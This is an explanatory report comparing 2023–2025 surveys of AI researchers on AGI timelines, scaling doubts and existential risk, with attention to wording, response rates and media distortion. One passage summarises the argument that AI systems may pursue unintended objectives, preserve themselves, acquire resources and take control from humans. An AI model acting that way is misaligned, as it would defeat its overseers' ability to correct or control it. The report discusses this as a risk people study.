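# Surveys and reports on AI researchers' views of AGI and AI risk, 2023–2025

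## Who polled AI researchers after ChatGPT, and how far can the polls be trusted?

Before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, academics had run a few surveys asking AI researchers where the technology was going and what harm it might do. Many more followed over the next few years, from the research group AI Impacts, the news site Axios, University College London (UCL), the Pew Research Center, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, a scientific society for the field) and some smaller academic teams. Their headline percentages often seem to conflict, in good part because each group asked different people in different ways.

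Many of the questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Pollsters define it differently or not at all. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set the threshold at AI that beats the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The UCL team, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked whether AGI is inevitable but did not define it. Someone could therefore doubt AGI in one of these polls and expect it in another without contradiction.

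Scaling means improving AI by training existing kinds of model with more computing power and data. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. A person's estimate of that probability is half-jokingly called their P(doom). Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value.

### The AI Impacts survey and its critics

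Other polls are usually compared with the one AI Impacts ran from October 5 to 24, 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. They also estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave far higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

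Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later sat on the panel for the society's own report, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited. He read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most people answering such surveys analyze the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funders, some of whom support effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the gravest threats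 to humanity.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to forecasting by poll. They think AI Impacts treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking for a probability hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science, and leaves respondents no room to frame the risk in their own way.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. On participation, she points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit on reaching the word "extinction". Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. On funding, she replies that money for this work has been easy to find and that much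 of it went to respondents, at $50 each. She concedes more on forecasting, agreeing that the numbers are rough guesses. But she says they are enough to refute the claim, which people had often made, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She adds that whatever governments decide about AI, they are relying on somebody's guesses.

The convincing reply on participation makes it hard to believe that committed alarmists produced the 5% figure. Dietterich's point about the built-in assumption applies only to the question about the overall effect of machine intelligence. The three questions specifically about extinction don't include that assumption, and their medians are as high or higher.

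Concerns about framing are harder to dismiss. All four wordings of the question mention extinction, so the similar results that AI Impacts stresses cannot show how many researchers would have raised the subject unprompted. The answers are also inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked a random subset about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, although that is a narrower event than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. The 50% date was 2047 for all human tasks and 2116 for all human occupations, which ought to be nearly the same thing. Grace herself lists this inconsistency among the survey's weaknesses, and adds that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The figure is good evidence that many researchers do not dismiss the danger, but it is a poor guide to how large the danger is.

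### Four ways of asking

AI Impacts asks for probability forecasts, which have the clear advantage that a pollster can measure change by repeating the same question. These forecasts record how strongly people believe something, but not whether the belief is accurate. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, experts have no track record on AGI that could be used to check their forecasts.

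Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. The median probability was 1% that such systems existed in 2024, 25% that they would exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The mean for 2024 was above 12%, so here too a minority gave much higher probabilities than the median. The team considers the forecasts more useful for understanding present attitudes than for predicting the technology.

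Agree-or-disagree items and other rating scales are quicker to answer, and with enough of them a pollster can see which opinions go together. Field used nine statements this way. The weakness of rating scales is vague wording. In a 2022 poll that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. One person may call a 1% chance plausible, while another may require 30%. In the best-known result of AAAI (2025), which also relies on verbal labels, 76% thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

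Rating scales can still track opinion over time if the wording changes little. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in the fall of 2019, and 68% wanted AI safety given more priority. When AI Impacts asked a similar question, the share was 49% in 2016, 68% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in 2023, so nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT was released.

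O'Donovan and colleagues asked the open-text question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per reply. The replies show what comes to mind when nobody has suggested an answer, which the AI Impacts questions cannot show. However, the 3% figure for existential risk does not measure how many respondents take it seriously, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well name misinformation as the top worry. The totals also depend on how the coders divided the categories, since they counted existential risk, "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" separately.

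Interviews show why researchers hold their views. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022. Field later had the language model Claude extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 of the transcripts, then turned the top nine into survey statements. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The sample was small and chosen for standing, so the interviews are useful for the arguments researchers gave, not for estimating how many in the field agree.

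### The polls side by side

Axios, the polling firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University twice put multiple-choice questions to computer science professors at top US universities. In the summer wave, 37% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, more than chose any other body, and about one in five said that AI would "definitely" stay under human control (Axios, *Exclusive survey*, 2023). Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, took the results to mean that a "human-crushing AI" does not concern most of the best-informed people. That is a generous reading, because the other respondents were split between saying AI would probably not escape control and saying it probably or definitely would. In the October wave, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up, and misinformation was the most common first choice for regulation, at 34% (Axios, *Expert survey*, 2023).

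Two other polls, one by Luye Bao and colleagues and one by Pew, compared experts with the public. The table's figures for both polls come from O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Poll | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Response rate | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept 16 – Oct 13, 2019 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524 | 17% | Rating scales |
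| Axios, first wave | July 14 – Aug 6, 2023 | Professors at 65 top US computer science programs | 213 | – | Multiple choice |
| Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | Oct 5–24, 2023 | Authors at six AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | Probability and date forecasts, rating scales |
| Axios, second wave | Oct 25–30, 2023 | Professors at 67 top US computer science programs | 216 | – | Multiple choice |
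| Dreksler and colleagues | May 8–30, 2024 | Authors at the same six conferences and journals | 582 | 6.2% | Forecasts, agree-or-disagree |
| O'Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | June 20 – July 22, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv | 4,260 analyzed | 7.6% reported | Lists, agree-or-disagree, open text |
| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | AAAI community | 475 | – | Multiple choice, rating scales |
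| Field | Published February 2025 | Mostly machine-learning authors, with some PhD students and safety researchers | 111 | 10% | Agree-or-disagree, before and after a short reading |
| Pew | Published April 2025 | "AI experts" | 1,013 | – | Multiple choice |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | Corresponding authors of AI articles | 2,352 | 8% | Ratings of risk and benefit |
| Field and colleagues | Aug – Sept 2025 | Leading researchers at companies and universities | 25 | – | Interviews |

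Most of the fieldwork dates from 2024, so papers from 2025 and 2026 that rest on it describe what researchers thought in 2024. The UCL questionnaire closed in July of that year. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a system trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, in September. Respondents to the UCL and Dreksler polls had therefore never used one, and such models were not yet widespread during much of the other polling. Opinion in this field can shift quickly after a major release. AI Impacts' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then by another thirteen years in the fourteen months that spanned the launch of ChatGPT.

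### Who answers

The UCL poll's response rate depends on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, using a standard formula that counts partial responses, but its findings are based on the 4,260 respondents (4.3%) who remained after incomplete questionnaires and those without recorded consent were excluded.

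AI Impacts contrasts a 4% response rate for the UCL survey with 15% for its own, but this comparison favors AI Impacts because its 15% includes everyone who entered any answer. The rates are 15% for AI Impacts and 7.6% for UCL if we count everyone who started, and 14% and 5.3% if we count only those who finished. AI Impacts' rate is still higher, but by a factor of about 2 to 2.6 rather than nearly 4.

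A low response rate does not prove a poll wrong, but it leaves room for self-selection, the distortion that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't. If a fraction *r* of those invited respond, and a share *p* of respondents and *q* of everyone else hold some opinion, the poll shows *p* but the true share is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. The error is therefore (1 − *r*)(*p* − *q*), whatever the number of respondents. At UCL's 4.3% response rate, if 50% of respondents held an opinion but only 40% of the rest did, the poll would show 50% when the true share was about 40.4%. Inviting ten times as many people would produce the same error at the same response rate. A bigger sample reduces only random error, which is about 1.5 percentage points either way for 4,260 randomly drawn respondents and about 9 for 111.

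The formula also makes it less important whose response rate is better. In this example, the error would still be 8.5 points at a 15% response rate, compared with 9.6 at 4.3%. Concealing the topic and checking who didn't respond probably help more than raising the response rate by a few points.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how far a self-selected audience's answers can differ from those of researchers. Before the event, at Harvard University, attendees answered a version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Their median fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for researchers. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the attendees were also a different population and answered a slightly altered question more than two years later.

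The direction of any skew in the researcher polls is mostly conjecture. AI Impacts has examined the question most closely. It found that women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a fuller response from them would have raised the risk figures. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspects that other people who get a lot of email did the same, which would tilt the sample toward junior researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment, assume some self-selection in their poll but don't estimate it. In the AAAI survey, people chose both whether to take part and which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered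 the questions on AI reasoning, and 79% of that group said the topic was relevant to their own research.

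## What did the AAAI panel and its survey find about AGI?

The AAAI report of March 2025 contains the opinions of two groups, the panel that wrote it and the people who answered its survey, and much of the coverage doesn't distinguish between them. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher then finishing her term as AAAI president, chose 24 experienced AI researchers for the panel, and they wrote 17 chapters between summer 2024 and spring 2025. They worked mostly through monthly online calls, with one full-day meeting in January, and brought in outside specialists on some topics. The specialists for the AGI chapter were Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal institute Mila, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research.

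The percentages come from a survey of the wider AAAI community, which had 475 respondents. According to AAAI, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, while about 20% were students. Of the respondents, 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Each chapter includes a short summary of the answers on its topic.

Each chapter of the report presents the views of a few invited experts, which the wider community may not share. For example, Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, who chaired the chapter on reasoning, want AI systems whose reasoning is guaranteed to be correct. Only 37.4% of the survey respondents who answered on that topic thought a process had to guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. The chairs concluded that the field should do more to communicate the value of formal methods.

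### Doubts about scaling

The survey's best-known question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Because the question was only about current approaches, someone who expects a new one within a few years could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon. They could even think AGI is inevitable, which is what the UCL team asked about. The panel didn't treat human-level machines as out of reach either. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), sees "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that perform at human level or beyond.

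*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats whether scaling is enough as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Some people think AGI requires only the current paradigm at sufficient scale, with incremental improvements to the architecture. Others think scaling will fall short, and some of them also suspect that current systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would succeed. Doubters with or without that further suspicion would have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey, but they could differ greatly on how soon AGI might come. Those without it can expect today's systems, scaled up, to help invent the architectures that replace them.

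The AGI chapter lists what the panel thinks is missing. According to the summary in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), current models have trouble with long-term planning and reasoning, generalizing beyond their training data, and continual learning (learning after training ends). They also have trouble with memory, with reasoning about causes and what would have happened otherwise, and with acting in the physical world. Brookings presents these limitations as the reason for the respondents' doubts. That is plausible, but it is an inference, because the list comes from the panel rather than from the respondents behind the 76% figure.

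RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most thought the field would need "a heavy dose" of symbolic AI, an older approach in which people write knowledge and logical rules into a system instead of leaving it to learn patterns from data.

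The "heavy dose" refers to the 61.8% who estimated that human-level reasoning needs at least 50% symbolic techniques. Only 24.8% said 75% or more, so the result does not show that a majority favored mostly symbolic systems.

The other 38.2% said 25% or less. Since the two shares add up to 100%, respondents apparently had no option between 25% and 50%, so anyone who thought the figure was about a third had to round up or down. It is also unclear whether "half symbolic" would mean half the code, half the computation or half the steps in an argument. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. Respondents could consistently think that symbolic methods are useful in practice but not part of the definition, but the answers don't suggest a worked-out theory of what AGI needs.

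The answers on factuality were different. Around 60% disagreed that factuality (not producing false statements) or the broader goal of trustworthiness would soon be solved. Respondents rated new neural network architectures highest among possible remedies for both, with 73% calling them important or very important for factuality and 77% for trustworthiness. Different people answered on different topics, so the comparison is loose. Still, the doubters seem to agree more on what won't be enough than on what to build instead.

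### How many people answered on AGI?

News stories usually give the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so 475 is only the maximum number who could have answered this one. About 261 people (55%) chose reasoning, and about 147 (31%) chose embodied AI. About 160 appear to have chosen ethics and safety, because the reported results of 58.75%, 49.38% and 55.63% match, after rounding, 94, 79 and 89 people out of 160.

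For a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error around a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share of 76%, the margin is about 4 percentage points if all 475 people answered, 5 if 261 did and 7 if only 147 did, so even the widest margin leaves a large majority.

Self-selection by topic could distort the result more than chance, but it would have to be severe to overturn the majority. If only 147 people answered on AGI, the majority among all 475 would disappear only if fewer than about 38% of the other 328 shared the doubt. If 261 answered, that threshold would drop to about 18% of the rest. The direction of any skew is also unclear, since people who find talk of AGI unserious may well have skipped the topic.

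The calculation doesn't cover members of the community who ignored the survey altogether. It also can't correct for the large share of respondents from academia, where, as the panel notes, researchers are not developing the leading models. Academics have less financial stake in scaling than company researchers do, but they also see less of what unreleased models can do. The 76% figure is a reliable description of the respondents, but a much less reliable one of the people who train the largest systems.

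### From "current AI approaches" to "large language models"

Rossi complains in her introduction that media coverage of AI often contains contradictory statements and blurs the line between perception and reality. The panel devoted a chapter to the problem. Coverage of the 76% figure is one example of this blurring.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* changed the question to one about scaling up large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made the same change in its headline, though its text refers to existing AI systems. Fortune (2025) kept the original wording but presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI. Gizmodo kept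 "current approaches" but made the answer more certain, changing "unlikely" to "will not be sufficient".

The change to LLMs alone is less serious than it looks, because if scaling all current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI, scaling one of them is no more likely to. Many respondents were probably thinking of LLMs anyway, since several criticized the field's overemphasis on LLMs in their written comments on AI agents.

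Even if language models cannot reach AGI alone, they are not necessarily a dead end, because they could still be a large part of a system that does. The chairs of the reasoning chapter, for instance, see promise in combining machine learning with formal reasoning, which does not imply abandoning language models.

The exact wording also matters for judging the answer later. The panel's chapters already discuss models that use outside tools, models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and "large reasoning models", all of which were arguably "current AI approaches" when people took the survey. Under AAAI's wording, an AI agent of 2026 is therefore probably relevant to what the researchers said, though a reader who knows only the Live Science version might dismiss it as no longer just a bigger language model.

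### The scaling answer in December 2026

AAAI has since organized expert discussions of AGI, though these were not new polls. UMBC, a university in Maryland, advertised an AAAI webinar on AGI for June 16, with Hoos, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, as speakers and Rossi as moderator. In December 2025, AAAI began a video series about the report with a discussion of AGI that again included Hoos.

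The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US group that helps set directions for computing research, ran a parallel exercise. For CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a task force held roundtables with AAAI Fellows in February and March 2025, and then with other AI researchers. The report is not an independent check on the survey, because the task force drew partly on the same community. Its authors also state that the ideas are their own, not those of the people they consulted.

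In July 2025, Brookings cited the 76% in arguing that AGI was remote, and added that LLMs showed no sign of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023. The second claim has held up poorly. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, the month AAAI published its report, METR estimated that the best model had a time horizon of about an hour on its largely software tasks, and found that this figure had been doubling about every seven months. Later models have far exceeded one hour.

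METR's results don't show that the 76% were wrong. METR measured how fast capabilities grew, whereas AAAI asked what scaling could achieve, and capabilities can grow for other reasons. In a simple model, growth depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses it. A method that is ten times as efficient raises the product tenfold without any scaling. Better algorithms have contributed substantially to the growth in capabilities, alongside more computing power, and a longer time horizon doesn't show how much each contributed.

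The survey's phrase "scaling up current AI approaches" can be read in two ways, which affects how strongly later progress counts against the doubters. If it meant only adding computing power and data to the methods of 2024, the progress since is weak evidence against them, because laboratories did much more than that. If it included steady refinement of the same basic technology, the progress counts against them, because this is roughly what the optimists predicted.

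*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates the question of whether current progress will continue from whether it leads to AGI, and METR's results bear mainly on the first. Of the weaknesses the panel listed, long-term planning and reasoning now looks the most doubtful. Anyone who answered "very unlikely" because models couldn't complete long tasks now has a much weaker reason for that answer. However, software tasks provide little evidence about continual learning or physical action, and Karen Myers, who chaired the panel's chapter on evaluation, warned that benchmark results do not necessarily carry over to new domains.

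### What researchers wanted done about AGI

When asked about priorities, 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of directly pursuing AGI, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. The choice was rather lopsided, since few people would argue for an unacceptable profile, and someone could want AGI on the condition that its risk-benefit profile was acceptable. The result is therefore stronger evidence of caution than of opposition to pursuing AGI.

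The answers on a halt support this reading. According to RTInsights, a notable minority wanted to stop AGI research until such systems could be fully controlled, while the majority either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. That majority combines two very different positions, since someone who thinks a halt is unenforceable may still want one. The panel described the AGI answers as "cautious yet forward-moving", which is a fair summary but also the panel's own interpretation.

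Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Russell, who chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, discuss the dispute behind such answers. They call it misleading to assume, as people often do, that "AI ethics" concerns present harms such as discrimination and "AI safety" concerns future ones such as human extinction. A self-driving car that hits pedestrians is a safety problem today, and building a machine with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical. A recommendation system that gradually draws people into conspiracy theories raises both kinds of concern.

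Conitzer and Russell attribute the division to the field's history. AI went through several "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much, and those who remained learned not to speculate about the future. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead, and people who followed this line of thought worried that machines more capable than humans would take control. Developers find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so a system may pursue something its makers never wanted. Conitzer and Russell add that almost any objective gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Meanwhile, researchers concerned with immediate harms found more support in universities and founded their own conferences. Some of them suspected companies of emphasizing extinction to make their products seem important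 and to distract from damage already done. Conitzer and Russell doubt that a company gains much from saying its technology will end humanity, but agree that immediate harms deserve attention.

Their best evidence that the two camps can work together is that the camps have already done so in opposing lethal autonomous weapons. They also point out that recent progress has made some once-futuristic questions practical, including how to align a system with what people want, and has made older problems such as fraud and deepfakes worse. The two camps still compete for time and money. Brookings accepts that misalignment is a real problem but argues that limited resources should go mostly to more urgent harms. Of the AAAI respondents on this topic, 57.86% were concerned about a lack of resources for ethics research.

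When respondents were asked to name pressing ethical challenges, and could give more than one, 75% named misinformation, 58.75% privacy and 49.38% responsibility. In addition, 55.63% thought the communities working on short-term and long-term concerns should coordinate more effectively. About 160 people answered, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the result cannot establish that most of the field agrees. The panel nevertheless described "a growing consensus" on coordinated and well-funded work, which a single survey cannot show without an earlier figure for comparison.

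Respondents were clearer about practical steps: 76.25% favored joint conferences, 74.38% education, 71.88% technical research and 60.62% regulation. Their written comments were less hopeful. Some thought AI ethics was too vague and too politically influenced to achieve much, and others doubted that more regulation would help when people ignore existing standards. One respondent who teaches in the field wrote, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs".

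## What do AI researchers say worries them most?

Misinformation topped the list of ethical challenges in the AAAI survey. It also came first when O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, and 77% chose it, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. But when the same researchers named their biggest worry in their own words, misinformation came third with 8.8%, and fewer than 11% named any single worry.

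The UCL team published its first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and a paper on researchers' worries in March 2026. It had invited people who posted papers on arXiv in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or language processing between January 2020 and February 2024 to take part. The team chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies also use it, but 77% of the 4,260 respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Of the respondents, 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), and all answered in English.

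As a group, the researchers surveyed were fairly positive about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 54% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, 33% saw a rough balance, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

### How the UCL team sorted the answers

The team tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the 3,718 replies by hand instead. One researcher began by sorting a tenth of the replies into 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51 after discussion, including one for replies that didn't address the question. Because a reply could go into more than one category, the published shares add up to about 137%.

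| Category | Share of replies | What the team put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labor |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
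| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

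The top two categories are hard to tell apart. The paper's example of misuse is a reply about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which could equally describe malicious use. Karanam, the team's main coder, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents who wrote about misuse gave a specific case, so it is often unclear whether they meant crime or carelessness.

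O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize worries about how people use AI. Nearly 25% of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The team contrasts these with a smaller set of worries about the technology itself and the people who make it, such as hype, poor performance, concentrated power, training data, systems nobody can explain and the profit motive. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the published shares add up to 26.8% for the four categories about use and 21.1% for these six.

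### Do only 3% prioritize existential risk?

According to the paper's abstract, "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks", a figure based on about 126 replies.

Some of the other categories contain related fears. In one reply under "disempowerment", a respondent predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable, which is close to the wording AI Impacts used in its extinction question. In a reply under "safety", a respondent warned that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready". Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment to the 3.4% gives 12.0%. The combined share for the five categories is at most 12.0%, because a reply that mentioned both extinction and alignment would be counted twice in that sum.

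The shares of the categories about use add up to 26.8%, but they cover just under 25% of replies because some replies were counted more than once. A similar overlap here would bring the 12.0% down to about 11%. The real figure for existential worry is probably lower still, since some of these replies had little to do with catastrophe. For example, one person in the "advanced AI" category called AGI "the most interesting one". On the other hand, the 12.0% leaves out malicious use, which would probably include anyone afraid that terrorists will use AI to kill millions.

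So the share could be three times the headline figure and still be a small minority. The ranking changes more. Existential risk is sixteenth in the full table, and Karanam stresses that it missed the top ten. If it were merged with neighboring categories, it could be first, ahead of malicious use. But a fair comparison would also merge the categories about use, and those would lead again.

This is consistent with the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and all feel sure that criminals will use AI for fraud. They might all answer the open-text question with malicious use and none with existential risk, even though their median in a forecasting survey would be 5%.

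If researchers worried in proportion to probability times damage, a 5% chance of extinction should outrank almost anything else, and far more than 3% of them should have named it. Perhaps they worry more about harms they can already see, or perhaps many who write "5%" on a form don't believe it firmly enough for it to trouble them. The UCL data can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way extinction doesn't seem to be a pressing concern for most researchers.

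O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" (a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor) rather than as a potential superintelligence. This fairly describes what researchers bring up unprompted. Most of the replies are about people using a tool badly or companies selling it badly, and could have been about many earlier technologies. One respondent dismissed a rogue superintelligence and worried instead about what people do with much "more 'stupid' AI".

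The team goes further, calling the result a "corrective" to AI safety research's focus on long-term risks, but a field can have good reasons to work on a danger that few people name as their top worry. Karanam more carefully concedes that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story". The share was about the same in universities and companies, and a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems. Karanam takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread well beyond the Silicon Valley circles where it began.

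### Believing that AGI is inevitable

The "normal technology" reading also has to fit the finding that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The question gave no definition or date, so agreement could mean anything from "within five years" to "eventually, if civilization lasts".

Respondents who thought AGI inevitable had different worries from those who disagreed. They were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Hype was about as common a worry among those who disagreed as malicious use was in the whole sample. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to worry about privacy (5% against 2%), which is harder to explain.

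Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In the whole sample, 29% favored this and 40% opposed it, according to Tech Brew. The group that thought AGI inevitable also worried more about existential risk, but those who worried may not be the same people who wanted speed. About 95% of the group named neither existential risk nor alignment, so we can infer almost nothing from the group's views on speed about the few who did.

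### Researchers and the public

The UCL team reused several questions from British polls to compare researchers with the public. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 57% of the UK public thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 28% thought the risks were greater. Among the researchers UCL surveyed, the figures were 87% and 9%. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI would have no positive impact, compared with 36% of the public.

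Researchers and the public were much closer on harms. Both put disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime at the top. After those, the public chose worse customer service, while researchers chose reduced social interaction. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading too much precision into these results, because they compared researchers from around the world in 2024 with British adults in 2023. However, they found no substantial differences when they looked at UK researchers separately. Both groups also chose from a ready-made list, which makes agreement more likely.

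American data show the same pattern. In 2025, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a study of 2,352 AI scientists in the *Journal of Risk Research*. It evidently uses the survey described in Bao's *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reports the same number of respondents and the same response rate. If so, the scientists answered in March and April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT was released. They worked at US institutions and had published on AI between 2010 and 2020, many of them in medicine, biology or engineering.

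Bao asked the scientists to rate how likely AI was to bring about each of five benefits and five harms, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The scientists expected far more good than a 2020 sample of the US public did. Their average rating was 5.2 for strengthening the economy, against the public's 3.7, and 5.3 for improving health, against the public's 4.0. Their expectations of harm were almost identical to the public's. They averaged 5.2 for giving some people too much power and 5.0 for displacing workers, and the public averaged 5.1 for both.

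Averages can't show whether the same person expects both the good and the harm, so Bao used latent class analysis, which sorts people by their whole pattern of answers. It assumes that respondents belong to a few hidden types, each with its own probability of giving each answer. If type *k* makes up a share π*ₖ* of the sample, and *pⱼₖ* is the chance that someone of that type gives a particular answer to question *j*, the probability of a full set of answers is Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* Π*ⱼ* *pⱼₖ*. Software finds the shares and probabilities that best fit the real answers for different numbers of types, with a penalty for each type added. The researcher then chooses a solution and names the types.

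The 2025 article used a closely related method, latent profile analysis, which works with numerical scores. The table compares the results that O'Donovan and colleagues quote from the article with those of Bao's dissertation.

| Type | Scientists, dissertation | Scientists, 2025 article | Public, 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risk, high benefit) | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive (low risk, high benefit) | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
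| Skeptical (high risk, low benefit) | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The ambivalent group hardly changed between the two analyses, so the finding that about four in ten scientists saw both high risks and high benefits seems reliable. But the skeptical group shrank by half and the ambiguous group tripled, although both analyses apparently used the same survey answers. The gap between scientists (40.9% ambivalent) and the public (21.2%) is also less certain than it looks, because the dissertation classed 29% of its 2020 public sample as ambivalent.

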